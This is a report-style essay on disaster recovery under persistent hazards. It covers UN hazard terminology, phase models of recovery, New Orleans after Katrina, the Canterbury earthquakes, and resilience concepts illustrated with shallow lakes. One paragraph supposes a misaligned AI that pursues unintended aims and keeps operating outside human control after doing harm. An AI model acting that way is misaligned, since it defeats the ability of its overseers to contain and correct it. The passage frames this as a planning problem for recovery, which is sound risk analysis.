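# Disaster recovery when the hazard does not end

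## Hazards, disasters and the assumption that the danger has passed

Disaster recovery is the work of restoring or improving livelihoods, services and institutions after a disaster. Governments and aid agencies commonly present it as the last part of a sequence in which an earthquake or flood strikes, rescuers save the people they can reach, and the survivors then rebuild. Researchers call such accounts phase models, and the best known divides recovery into four stages. The sequence fits many disasters, but it fits badly where the cause of the damage is still at work, as on radioactive land, in a malarial district or in a city under bombardment. A hazard that can still do harm during recovery is a persistent hazard. People have repaired houses, run clinics and planned for the future while living with many such hazards. Evidence of how they managed is scattered across disaster research, epidemiology,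 military history and humanitarian policy.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, disaster

Most of the official vocabulary comes from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). Experts nominated by states agreed on the terms over three sessions in Geneva in 2015 and 2016, and the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed them the following February.

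The group defined a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or harm to the environment. Because the harm need only be possible, an active fault under a town is a hazard even when the ground is still. When the fault slips, the result is a hazardous event, which the group defined as the manifestation of a hazard in a particular place during a particular period. Everyday speech treats the two as the same, and this causes much of the trouble with recovery planning, because a hazard can remain after a hazardous event ends.

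Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets where a hazard can reach them. If a river floods an empty plain, nobody is exposed. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or things more susceptible to harm. Two families on the same flooded street have the same exposure, but the one in a mud-brick house with no savings is far more vulnerable than the one in a concrete house with insurance. The group added a positive counterpart, capacity, meaning the strengths and resources a community can use to manage risk.

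A disaster is a serious disruption of a community or society that occurs when hazardous events combine with exposure, vulnerability and limited capacity. A hazard alone does not cause one, so people who cannot remove a persistent hazard can still lower the risk of another disaster by moving out of its reach, strengthening their buildings or storing more water.

Experts have disagreed about what to count as a hazard. The 2016 definition leaves out armed conflict because international humanitarian law and national legislation already govern it. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC), which represents scientific organisations, then set out to compile a full inventory, and UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020) lists 302 hazards. To qualify, a hazard had to be able to affect a community, have measurable components in space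 and time, and be something people can take measures against before and after it occurs. The review excludes complex human activities in which no single hazard or limited set of hazards could be identified, cascades of hazards, and underlying drivers such as climate change.

PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* lists all 281 entries in the current inventory. They include international and non-international armed conflict, explosive ordnance, malaria, antimicrobial resistance, radioactive material and malware, but there is no entry for AI systems. PreventionWeb's *Conflict* page adapts its definitions of armed conflict from the International Committee of the Red Cross. These depend on who is fighting and, for non-international conflicts, on how organised the parties are and how intense the violence is. Neither definition specifies a duration. From here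 on, "hazard" has this wider sense and covers any process, agent or actor that can cause harm, including armies.

### Response, restoration, reconstruction, recovery

In the UN General Assembly's terminology, response means action taken directly before, during or immediately after a disaster to save lives, protect health and meet basic needs. Rehabilitation means restoring basic services and facilities. Reconstruction means rebuilding infrastructure, housing and livelihoods over the medium and long term. Recovery, the broadest term, means restoring or improving livelihoods, health, assets and activities across the affected society. Restoration has no separate entry and appears only in the definitions of the other terms.

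The experts conceded that no sharp line divides response from recovery, since temporary housing and emergency water supplies often continue long into the rebuilding. A deeper difficulty is that people use the same words for different aims. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (1999), in *The Disaster Recovery Process*, reviewed how researchers and relief workers used five common labels and found little agreement. His impressions of the usage, which he offered as impressions, ran as follows:

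| Label | What its users mostly seem to mean |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Rebuilding physical structures |
| Restoration | Putting physical and social patterns back nearly as they were |
| Rehabilitation | Restoring people more than things, often to a better level than before |
| Restitution | Returning property to its rightful owners, usually by legal action |
| Recovery | Bringing the situation to some acceptable level, which may or may not be the old one |

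In his example, an official promises a family that their house will be restored, meaning that it will be as it was, but the family understands that they will get a better one. Both sides use ordinary language in good faith, and they quarrel only later. The American National Red Cross once had a similar problem when it gave aid according to need rather than loss. Some families ended up living better than before the disaster, while others who had lost much more received the same help and ended up well below their old standard of living.

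The choice of term also matters when the hazard persists. Restoring a village on a contaminated plain, in the strict sense, restores its exposure to the contamination too. Recovery in the looser sense of reaching an acceptable level allows building less, building elsewhere or accepting a different way of life, but someone must then decide what is acceptable and for whom.

Quarantelli did not prescribe definitions of the terms and asked only that people state what they mean. For his own purposes, he defined recovery as the period after the impact, and after people's crisis needs have been met, in which they act deliberately to make daily life routine again. He stressed the process over the end product, so the new routines might be the old ones or something quite different. The definition suits the disasters he had in mind, but in a town still under fire the impact has not ended and people's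 crisis needs have not been met. He acknowledged that the research behind it was biased towards Western societies and sudden disasters.

### The assumption

Much of recovery planning assumes, usually without saying so, that the hazardous event has ended before rebuilding starts. The damage is then a fixed quantity that assessors can count, donors can fund and builders can finish repairing. The UN General Assembly's terminology states this assumption plainly in its entry on economic loss. Direct losses, meaning the destruction of physical assets, "usually happen during the event or within the first few hours after", and assessors often measure them soon afterwards to estimate the cost of recovery and support insurance claims. Indirect losses such as lost trade take longer to appear, but they too result from a single event that has ended.

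Disaster specialists know that disasters do not always end so cleanly. The same terminology covers slow-onset disasters such as drought and epidemic disease, frequent disasters whose effects accumulate until they become chronic, and residual risk, the risk that remains when every protective measure is in place. UNDRR described a general shift from managing disasters as events to managing risks. *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) states that hazardous events rarely occur singly, and adds a section to each profile on what can trigger the hazard and what it can trigger in turn. These corrections help more with assessing risk before a disaster than with rebuilding afterwards, which still tends to start from a final count of losses.

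The assumption that the danger has passed is not literally true even of earthquakes, because the fault is still there when rebuilding begins. A town needs large earthquakes to be rare enough that new buildings will, on average, be used for decades before the next one, and its builders need to know roughly what forces to design for. The hazard can remain as long as its events are rare and rebuilding does not trigger them.

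A hypothetical town of 10,000 homes illustrates why it matters whether the danger has passed. An earthquake ruins 2,000 of the homes, and aftershocks do some further damage before dying away. The town's builders can repair 100 homes a month, so the work takes 20 months, and the assessors' estimate from the first weeks stays roughly right to the end.

Now suppose that a besieging army has ruined the same 2,000 homes and its guns ruin another 60 each month. The builders still repair 100 a month, so the number of ruined homes falls by only 40 a month and the work takes 50 months instead of 20. If the town then sends half its builders to dig shelters and mend the defences, the rest repair only 50 homes a month, and the number of ruined homes rises by ten every month for as long as the siege lasts. Any estimate of the total cost is then out of date within a month.

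A town under attack has good reason to divert labour, concrete, fuel and money from repair to defence, because without shelters and defences more people would die and more homes would be ruined. It also gets less help from outside. Quarantelli observed that nearby communities usually converge on a stricken town with assistance, but that they provide less when the disaster has struck them too. In a siege, the attacker deliberately cuts off this help.

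The third difference is timing, which does harm even in months without shelling. A workshop that takes five years to earn back its cost is worth building only if it will probably stand for longer than that. After an earthquake, an owner can roughly estimate that chance. In a siege, it depends on the intentions of commanders who have good reason to hide them, and a quiet month may mean that the army is leaving or that it is waiting for ammunition. UNDRR and ISC noted a similar problem across societal hazards, the group that includes armed conflict. Apart from financial shocks, they found, most of these hazards give no clear signs from which anyone could foresee the triggering event. Owners who cannot tell when it will be safe to invest tend to delay, or to spend on things that are cheap, quick and movable.

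The town still cannot postpone recovery until the siege is over, because people need water this week and schooling this year. Repairs go ahead during the danger, and the main decisions are what to repair, how well, and how much to hold back for the next round of damage.

### An ordering of hazards by how they behave

The UN inventory sorts hazards by origin into eight types, including geological, biological, technological and societal. For someone deciding whether to rebuild, a hazard's origin is less useful than its behaviour, especially what happens to it when people protect themselves against it. The ordering by behaviour below was devised for this report and has no official standing.

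1. Hazards that have ended. The ground has settled or the floodwater has drained away. The damage is fixed, and what remains is a problem of money, labour, land and politics.
2. Hazards that remain but do not react. Radioactive caesium in soil, a fire in a coal seam and a buried shell can all do harm for years. Their behaviour depends on physical conditions and owes nothing to anybody's plans, so people can measure and map them, and a barrier that works this year will probably work next year if someone maintains it.
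3. Hazards that evolve without foresight. Bacteria, viruses and malaria parasites have no plans either, but a drug kills the susceptible ones and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. The countermeasure itself changes the hazard, and heavy use can wear it out.
4. Hazards directed by an opponent. Armies, insurgents and the organised intruders who settle into computer networks can watch a repair and choose their next move accordingly. They may strike a power station precisely because engineers have just mended it. Unlike bacteria, they can also be open to threats and bargains.
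5. Hazards kept going by people who profit from them. A militia commander who lives on checkpoint tolls loses his income when peace comes. Recovery money can then feed the hazard, for example when aid convoys pay the tolls, and some of those who profit may be on the side that is supposedly trying to end the danger.

The list does not rank hazards by severity, and contaminated ground can outlast any war. Real disasters also involve more than one entry. UNDRR and ISC describe a tropical storm that causes a landslide and floods drains and sewers, after which cholera may follow. The storm has ended by the time cholera, the evolving hazard, takes hold. A siege usually leaves unexploded shells and often has its profiteers, so a town may face several of these hazards in the same street and need a different approach to each.

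Whether recovery can begin before the hazard ends also matters in a case with no full precedent, in which a misaligned AI remains active while people try to repair the harm it has done. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It remains active if it is still running somewhere and can still act, by sending messages, using accounts, spending money or directing people and machines. If operators have shut down every copy, the hazard has ended, however bad the damage, and ordinary recovery planning applies. Loss of control is the situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers both sudden and gradual loss of control, and traces each step by step from the initial hazard to the resulting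 harm, where recovery begins. Published plans for responding to a loss of control include a recovery step, and it matters a great deal whether that step has to wait for containment, which means cutting the system off from whatever it needs to spread or act, without necessarily destroying it.

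## Phase models of disaster and the critique of them

Sociologists were the first to divide disasters into stages, which they used to describe how stricken towns behaved. About fifty years later, emergency planners turned those stages into a rule about the order in which people should work. This matters for persistent hazards because the order was based on what usually followed explosions and earthquakes.

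### From Halifax to the disaster cycle

*Tracking the evolution of the disaster management cycle* (Coetzee and van Niekerk, 2012) traces phase models back to Samuel Prince's 1920 study of how Halifax, Canada, responded after two ships collided in its harbour in 1917 and caused a massive explosion. Prince described an emergency period of confusion and panic, then a transition in which organised groups such as the army brought rescue and relief. Rehabilitation followed when people realised that relief was only a temporary cure and began to restore their ordinary habits.

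Other researchers revised the sequence over the next half-century. In 1932 the sociologist L. J. Carr proposed that all social change runs from a triggering event through dislocation to a new equilibrium, and applied this pattern to disasters. Powell, working in psychology, listed eight stages in 1954: conditions before the disaster, warning, threat, impact, inventory (when survivors take in the scale of the damage), rescue, remedy and recovery. Chapman reworked six of these in 1962 and added that training people beforehand could reduce deaths at impact. Each scheme had a single impact followed by recovery.

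These researchers described disasters rather than advising officials. Planners began using phase models in the 1970s, when disasters killed more people and cost more than in earlier decades, and they wanted to spend money before a disaster as well as after it. In 1975 Baird, O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner, at the University of Bradford, drew one of the first diagrams to show the phases as a cycle, running from relief through rehabilitation, reconstruction, mitigation, preparedness and warning to the next disaster. Coetzee and van Niekerk argue that such diagrams inherited their phases from the older descriptive studies. They point out that the same ideas of emergency, relief and rehabilitation recur throughout, but concede that scholars still dispute whether any early study directly shaped the cycle.

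Later versions had between two and six phases. The version familiar from US emergency management has four, which *Stop going around in circles* (Bosher, Chmutina and Van Niekerk, 2021) defines roughly as follows. Mitigation means measures that limit the harm a hazard can do, such as levees or stricter building codes. Preparedness means the knowledge and capacity to anticipate a disaster and cope with it. Response and recovery, which have much the same meanings as given earlier, follow the disaster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster aid in the United States, has presented phases like these as a circle.

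### The 1977 model and its tenfold rule

The most precise phase model covers only what happens after the impact. In *Reconstruction Following Disaster* (1977), Haas, Kates and Bowden studied rebuilding after disasters including the earthquakes in San Francisco (1906), Alaska (1964) and Managua (1972). They called recovery "ordered, knowable, and predictable" and divided it into four overlapping periods. A book from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy (2017) describes their work as the first comprehensive, long-term study of recovery.

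In the emergency period, people search for survivors, feed and shelter the homeless, establish order, clear the main roads and drain floodwater. Restoration, which here means only patching up what can be repaired, starts before the emergency is over. Crews fix power lines, water mains and damaged houses, often with makeshift repairs, while schools reopen and evacuees begin to return. Replacement reconstruction then provides the infrastructure, housing and jobs that the destroyed city and its former population need. In the last period, commemorative or betterment reconstruction, the city builds memorials and takes on projects meant to leave it better than before.

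In the model, each period lasts about ten times as long as the one before. A one-week emergency would mean about ten weeks of restoration and almost two years of reconstruction. The rule is appealing because planners know the length of the emergency early. *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues 2007) treats that length as an overall measure of how much damage a place has suffered and how well it can respond, both of which also affect the later periods.

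The evidence cited for the tenfold ratio, in which restoration and reconstruction each last about ten times as long as the phase before, comes from studies of earthquakes in Italy, Nicaragua and the United States, and of American floods. In San Francisco the emergency lasted 4 weeks, restoration 40 weeks and reconstruction 9 years, or nearly 12 times as long as restoration. The ratio is much looser for the commemorative period. *The Disaster Cycle*, a lecture page from California State University, Long Beach, suggests that after a one-week emergency this period might arrive at 1,000 weeks or as early as 200 to 300.

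Haas, Kates and Bowden also explained why cities tend to come back in the same shape. Residents already have a plan for rebuilding, which is the city they remember, and every new design has to compete with it. Most people start rebuilding whether or not the planners have finished. This habit speeds recovery when the hazard has ended, but it puts people back in danger when the hazard continues.

### The timetable in New Orleans

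Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005. The floodwalls failed within hours, and water covered about 80% of the city. A year later, Robert Kates and three co-authors compared the city's progress with the timetable in the 1977 model, which Kates had developed with two others. Kates had a stake in the result, but they reported openly where the figures fit badly.

| Period | San Francisco, 1906 | New Orleans by the tenfold rule | New Orleans as Kates and colleagues gave it |
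|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 4 weeks | 6 weeks (the starting figure) | 6 weeks |
| Restoration | 40 weeks | 60 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Reconstruction | 9 years | 600 weeks, or 11½ years | 8 to 11 years, projected |

The emergency lasted six weeks, until engineers had pumped the city dry, and was the longest of any disaster in the comparison. Restoration then finished 20 weeks earlier than the rule predicted, but only if the near-completion of levee repairs counts as its end. At that point, most of the services with available data, including electricity, gas, schools, hospitals and food shops, were still running at less than half their former capacity. Many residents had not come back, so nobody was there to use some of what crews could have repaired.

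Kates and colleagues gave two explanations for the early finish. The first was that governments had put exceptional money and leadership into the levees. The second was that a competent response would have ended the emergency in four weeks, as in San Francisco, and the rule would then have implied 40 weeks of restoration, as observed. The second explanation saves the rule by changing its input, and a rule that users can adjust in this way is very hard to refute.

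The length of the emergency, from which the later phases are calculated, is also a matter of judgement. Kates and colleagues note that the emergency could have lasted 14 weeks if it ended when the emergency shelters closed on 3 December. The tenfold rule then gives 140 weeks of restoration and 1,400 weeks of reconstruction, or about 27 years. A four-week emergency gives under eight years of reconstruction, so a ten-week difference in the emergency changes the estimate by about nineteen years. The model did better as a guide to scale, since it predicted that reconstruction would take a decade or so when many people hoped for a quick return. Even that may have been optimistic, because the CSULB page, last revised in 2021, lists New Orleans as still contesting the direction of its reconstruction.

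By the paper's count, New Orleans had 27 major river floods or hurricane disasters in 288 years, about one every 11 years, so the reconstruction projected in the timetable would last nearly as long as the average gap between disasters. Most of the 27 were far smaller than Katrina, and the city did not start from nothing each time. But after each one it rebuilt, often expanded, and raised its levees to hold back a storm like the last one. The higher levees encouraged people to settle on lower ground, where a larger storm would do more damage.

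### Overlapping phases and uneven recovery

Critics first challenged the order of the stages, and later the arithmetic. Rubin, Saperstein and Barbee studied 14 disasters across the United States in 1985 and found that recovery work followed neither the 1977 sequence nor any other logical one. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy notes that none of the 14 was a catastrophe and that the research covered only the first 12 to 24 months, so it provides little evidence about a decade of reconstruction. But it did cover the period when, according to the model, the handover from emergency to restoration should be clearest, and the researchers did not find one.

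In *Reconsidering the phases of disaster*, Neal (1997) extended the objection to phases in general. He argued that they overlap, recur and have several dimensions at once, so researchers should not treat them as separate blocks of time. Recurrence is the most serious of these problems for phase models when the hazard persists. The 1977 model already allowed its periods to overlap, and Kates and colleagues accepted that they do. But a town that goes back from rebuilding houses to digging out survivors no longer follows the model's sequence.

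The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy attributes the overlap to what it calls time compression. After a disaster, a city has to do decades of building in a few years, and some processes speed up far more easily than others. Neighbours can organise in days, but an approval from several levels of government takes nearly as long as ever. Savings, insurance payments and public grants also arrive at different speeds. So one household may be laying new foundations while the family next door waits for a permit.

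Money makes the differences between groups larger. A year after the San Francisco earthquake, 74% of a sample of unskilled workers had disappeared from the area, compared with 40% of white-collar workers. Eugenie Rovai looked for a similar gap after the 1992 earthquakes in Humboldt County, California, by sorting news stories about two towns by the stage of the 1977 model they described. Rio Dell, much the poorer town, moved through the stages well behind picturesque Ferndale. Her method measured news coverage, which is only a rough guide to repair. She and Christine Rodrigue later found that Los Angeles newspapers gave richer and whiter neighbourhoods more attention after the Northridge earthquake, and that neglected neighbourhoods, a few of them rich, recovered more slowly.

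Tierney and Oliver-Smith, in *Social Dimensions of Disaster Recovery*, warn that officials who assume a whole region is at the same stage of recovery can choose the wrong kind of help and harm the people they mean to serve. Recovery can also go backwards, as it did for families who, after Katrina, moved into homes they believed were permanent and then had to move again.

### The circle and the helix

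Another weakness of the disaster management cycle is its circular shape, in which recovery always leads to the next disaster. Bosher and colleagues object that this wrongly implies either that people need a disaster before they will reduce risk, or that all their efforts to reduce it will end in another disaster. The comedian Jon Stewart had already made the same point on television in 2005, when he observed that FEMA's chart began with a response to a disaster and led back to one.

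Bosher and colleagues propose a helix instead, a coil that runs from left to right. The horizontal axis is time, without fixed units, and the vertical axis is the resources and effort people spend. A disaster sets off a loop of response and recovery, which merges into mitigation and preparedness. If that work succeeds, the next loop comes later and is smaller, and eventually there may be no more disasters. If people spend everything on response, the loops can grow. Bosher and colleagues write that in Madagascar and Mozambique, a cyclone can exhaust the available resources, so a much weaker hazard can cause the next disaster.

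The helix improves on the circle because it allows more than one possible future, and the hazard can persist while the harm it does shrinks. But its scenarios are hypothetical and its axes have no measurements, so nobody can use it to forecast a recovery. It also works best when people have some time between disasters to reduce risk. Under weekly shelling, the loops would merge. Buijs, Sauer and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery under consecutive disasters*, come closer to that condition by studying disasters that strike before people have recovered from the last one. They argue that the combined harm can exceed the sum of the harm each disaster would do separately, because displacement and weakened institutions leave a society more vulnerable. Rebuilding against one hazard can also increase vulnerability to another.

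*From rigidity traps towards reparative disaster governance and management* (Eriksen, Kirschner and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism of phase diagrams to institutions. It describes "rigidity traps", which are standard policies and practices, built around the four phases, that lock people into fixed cycles of decision and action. These traps keep in place the conditions that led to the disaster, and the paper argues that governments should look instead at the history behind those conditions and at who bears the harm. The paper uses examples chosen for their wide relevance. These can show that such traps exist, but not how common they are or how far a phase model causes rigidity that budgets and property interests might produce without it. Several of the same researchers, in Simon, O'Grady and colleagues (2025), object that disaster studies still treats each disaster as a single, isolated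 event.

### What the phases are still good for

Most critics keep the phases in some form. Bosher and colleagues say the four phases have "rightly endured" because they match the practical work of managing disasters. Search teams, hospital managers, bridge engineers and housing lenders need different skills, equipment and sources of money. The labels help a government decide which agency does what and notice when nobody is doing one of the jobs, even if the jobs do not happen in order.

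*Response and recovery*, an editorial in the journal *Prehospital and Disaster Medicine*, defends recovery as a separate phase. Some aid workers recognised only a transition from relief to development, which the editorial argues confuses the purpose of the aid and draws attention away from helping a society to recover. Bottled water, for example, is relief because it keeps people alive, while repairing the waterworks is recovery because it restores a function they had before. If a budget has no heading for such repairs, they may not get done.

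The South African government's 1998 green paper on disaster management kept the categories but dropped the sequence. Under its "expand-contract" model, all the activities run in parallel, and each takes more or less effort as conditions change. Bosher and colleagues describe this model but prefer their helix. The older model may be more useful for a persistent hazard, because a besieged city can expand its rescue work after a night of shelling and reduce it the following week without declaring that recovery has begun or stopped.

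The defence fails if the labels are used as dates again. If a finance ministry releases recovery money only after officials declare the response over, people under a continuing threat will get none, however sensible the categories are. So whether phases do harm depends largely on the rules attached to them.

### Canterbury, where the earthquakes continued

The Canterbury earthquakes in New Zealand were a direct test of the timetable, because the hazard struck again after recovery had started. On 4 September 2010 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake shook the region around Christchurch. It killed nobody, but it damaged older commercial buildings and caused liquefaction, in which waterlogged soil behaves like a liquid. This wrecked the ground under some neighbourhoods.

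In *After Great Disasters*, Johnson and Olshansky describe a government that moved quickly into recovery. It appointed a recovery minister within two days, and parliament passed a special law in a single day, 14 September. The Earthquake Commission, the state insurer, took charge of repairing insured homes and mapped 22,500 properties with land damage. For the 3,300 worst damaged, it planned to repair the land across whole areas and probably demolish and rebuild the houses.

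On 22 February 2011 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck about 6 kilometres from the city centre, compared with 44 kilometres for the September earthquake. It killed 185 people and tripled the number of severely affected properties. After two more large aftershocks in June, the cabinet dropped the plan for repairing the worst land, sorted the region's damaged properties into new zones and offered to buy out people in the "red zone". The government had to redo the damage assessment and repair planning it had already done.

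If the September emergency lasted two weeks, the tenfold rule would give 20 weeks of restoration, and Christchurch should have been starting several years of reconstruction by late February, 24 weeks after the earthquake. After another earthquake that month, rescuers were instead pulling people out of collapsed buildings. A planner could restart the timetable from February, but would then have to decide whether to restart it again after the June earthquake. It is also unclear when the February emergency ended. Officials closed off the city centre for safety and demolition, and the last sections reopened only after about two and a half years. Counting that whole period as the emergency would give 25 years of restoration and 250 years of reconstruction.

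Work from every stage of the 1977 model went on at the same time. In May 2011, while the city centre was closed, the city council began asking residents how to make it better and received more than 106,000 suggestions. That September, an alliance of public bodies and construction companies started a five-year programme to rebuild pipes and roads. The partners shared the risk because they could not define the scope of the work well enough for a simple contract.

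*Governing the Canterbury Earthquake Recovery, 2010–2011* (Brookie) reports that by March 2012 the region had recorded more than 10,000 aftershocks, over 3,000 of them noticeable. *Aftershock communication during the Canterbury Earthquakes, New Zealand* (Becker, Wein and colleagues, 2015) found that people needed aftershock information to assess damaged buildings, write new building standards and prepare for the next tremor. In the disaster cycle, these tasks belong to response, recovery and preparedness respectively. The Earthquake Commission eventually received more than 504,500 claims from over 13 separate events, so it could not treat the damage as the result of one earthquake.

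The assumption that the danger had passed may have led to deaths as well as delays. PreventionWeb's *Reconstruction in New Zealand Post 2010-11 Christchurch Earthquakes* rates the response and planning as efficient and effective overall, but records criticism that the city council's business-as-usual policy after the September 2010 earthquake left people exposed to the one in February 2011. Most of the dead were in two buildings that collapsed, and the criticism does not establish that a more cautious policy would have closed them.

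Canterbury also supports the case for having a recovery phase. According to PreventionWeb's *Recovery Collection*, reviews after the earthquakes concluded that New Zealand's main emergency law lacked provisions for planning and carrying out recovery. Parliament had to pass special laws while the aftershocks continued, and the last of them ran until June 2021, almost eleven years after the first earthquake. That is close to the decade or more that Haas, Kates and Bowden expected major reconstruction to take, although recovery did not follow their sequence of phases. Their estimate held partly because the aftershocks weakened enough for builders to finish, whereas the danger from contaminated ground or an army may not ease. The earthquakes also used up a national disaster fund of nearly NZ$6 billion, and Johnson and Olshansky cite an estimate that refilling it will take 30 years.

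## Three meanings of resilience, and how recovery is measured

Phase models do not measure how well a place has recovered, and they mostly assume that it can still return to its old condition. Researchers discuss both issues under the term resilience, which they use in at least three ways. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its earlier state. Ecological resilience is how large a shock it can absorb before it shifts to a different state. Transformation is deliberate change to a different kind of system when people cannot keep the old one. The three lead to different decisions for the managers of a lake that receives too much fertiliser.

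### A lake that can be clear or turbid

Shallow lakes in farming country tend to be either clear, with plants growing across the bottom, or cloudy with algae and mud. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how each condition maintains itself. In a clear lake, the plants hold down the mud, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. Without plants, waves and feeding fish stir up the mud, fish eat the tiny animals, and the algae multiply. Too little light then reaches the bottom for plants to grow back.

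Phosphorus washing off farmland feeds algae in shallow lakes, but the water can stay clear for years while the inflow rises. In the computer model behind *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, a clear lake abruptly turns turbid when the inflow reaches 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, and it clears again only when the inflow falls to 1.3. Between those two figures, the lake can stay either clear or turbid, depending on its history. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, found it in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, where underwater plants collapsed as phosphorus rose around 1970 and came back only at much lower concentrations.

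### Speed of return and room for shocks

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) separated two properties that ecologists had been treating as one. He called a system stable if it returned quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilient if it could absorb change and keep the same relationships among its parts. One of his examples was a small crater lake in Italy that stayed much the same while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, in about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, a road that slightly altered how water drained into the lake, and the whole lake changed rapidly.

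Holling's later essay, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), gave the two properties the names used here. He argued that engineers and many economists assume a system has one stable state, or can be designed to have only one. Return time is then a reasonable measure, because the system has no other stable state to move into. If a second state exists, a manager also needs to know how far the system is from the boundary between the two.

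A small model from Scheffer and colleagues shows how the two measures relate. In slightly altered notation, it is

dx/dt = a − bx + c · xᵖ / (xᵖ + kᵖ)

Here x is the amount of nutrient held in algae, which make the water turbid, a is the inflow of nutrient from the land, and b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrient. The last term is recycling within the lake, which is slight until x nears the threshold k and then rises steeply towards its maximum, c.

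With illustrative values of b = c = k = 1, p = 8 and an inflow of 0.5, the lake can settle at an x of about 0.50 (clear) or about 1.45 (turbid), and the boundary between the two is exactly 1. If a storm raises x to 0.9, the lake returns to 0.50, but if the storm raises it to 1.1, the lake moves on to 1.45, even though no more fertiliser is arriving than before.

If the inflow rises to 0.65, the clear state moves only to 0.71, and a visitor might notice little difference. But the boundary drops to 0.82, so a shock less than a quarter as large as before can push the lake out of its clear state. Small disturbances also take about 2.7 times as long to fade. At an inflow of about 0.66, the clear state disappears.

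Return time therefore gives some information about ecological resilience. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* gives the same general rule, that a lake near its tipping point recovers more slowly and is easier to tip. But Scheffer and colleagues warned that early signs of a shift are hard to obtain because the lake's state changes little beforehand. To see recovery slowing, someone would have to time it after many storms over the years.

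Managers can also raise one kind of resilience at the expense of the other. Holling's best-known case is the spruce budworm, an insect that is rare in most years but sometimes breaks out and kills much of the mature fir in the forests of eastern Canada. The outbreaks let spruce and birch survive alongside the fir, so the forest persists even though it fluctuates wildly. In the 1950s and 1960s, insecticide kept the trees alive and the pulp industry built more mills. By Holling's account, this left both the forest and the economy more vulnerable to an outbreak worse than any before. The levees of New Orleans had a similar effect by encouraging people to settle on lower ground. Mowing the plants in a lake may help boat owners for a summer, but it can tip the lake into the turbid state when the inflow lies between the two critical values.

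### When the old state is out of reach

Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, asked what people can do about a system's resilience. They compared two remedies for a turbid lake. Managers can lock up the phosphorus with chemicals, which may return the lake to a clear state but leaves it as easy to tip as before. Or farmers can change how they use the land so that less phosphorus builds up in the soil, which makes the clear state more robust. Scheffer and colleagues describe another quick method. In whole-lake experiments, removing most of the fish for a time could return a lake to a lasting clear state if nutrient levels were not too high.

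Sometimes neither approach is enough. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Accumulated change courts ecosystem catastrophe*, people have been adding phosphorus to the mud of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin for 150 years, and the phosphorus stored in soils and sediments makes the damage hard to reverse. Walker and colleagues call the remaining option transformability, the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when existing conditions have become untenable. In the lake district of northern Wisconsin, local people and scientists imagined four such futures, including one built around theme-park tourism and another around tribal initiatives after a fall in population. Ranchers in south-eastern Zimbabwe made such a change after decades of cattle ranching had degraded the grassland. A severe drought in the early 1980s led them to remove their livestock and fences and run the land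 jointly for wildlife tourism and hunting.

Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) added in *Resilience Thinking* that transformation at smaller scales can help a larger system persist. For example, a region might keep its farms and towns by letting one lakeside resort become something else.

The three kinds of advice conflict most clearly when applied to the same lake. Suppose a clear lake receives 3.5 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day and turns cloudy after a storm. An adviser who cares about return time would spend the budget on clearing the water before the swimming season. One who cares about ecological resilience would notice that 3.5 is close to 3.7 and pay farmers to use less fertiliser, even if that meant a murky summer.

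If the lake tips anyway and the farms cannot get the inflow below 1.3, the first adviser would keep treating the water every year, and the second would wait for a threshold the farms cannot reach. An adviser who favours transformation would ask how the town could earn a living beside a turbid lake. If the town chooses transformation too early, it may give up a lake it could have saved.

These arguments depend on the lake having two stable states, which newer research disputes. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, tested data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated lakes with and without two stable states to learn what each would look like in the records. The real lakes matched the simulations without two states. When the researchers averaged the data over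 several years, algae rose and fell predictably with nutrients.

Most of the 902 lakes had too few years of data for the longer averages, so the five-year comparison used only 99. In those, phosphorus and nitrogen explained 84% of the variation in algae, compared with 71% with single-year data. The study suggests that many lakes recover gradually as pollution falls, and the simple picture of one equilibrium works well for them, though it does not rule out that some lakes flip. The lake is still a clear way to explain the three ideas, but planners have to find out whether their particular town, power grid or economy has a tipping point.

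### Measuring the loss after one shock

Engineers needed a number that they could compare between buildings, networks and cities. In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and his colleagues proposed one in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. They plotted the quality of a system's function, Q, from 0 to 100%, against time. An earthquake at time t₀ makes the line drop, and repairs bring it back to 100% at time t₁. The loss of resilience is the area between full function and actual function:

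Loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Suppose an earthquake cuts a town's water supply to 40% of normal and crews restore it at a steady pace over ten months. The gap between normal and actual supply starts at 60 percentage points and shrinks to zero, so its area over time is half of 60 times 10, or 300 percentage-point-months, the same total loss as three months with no water.

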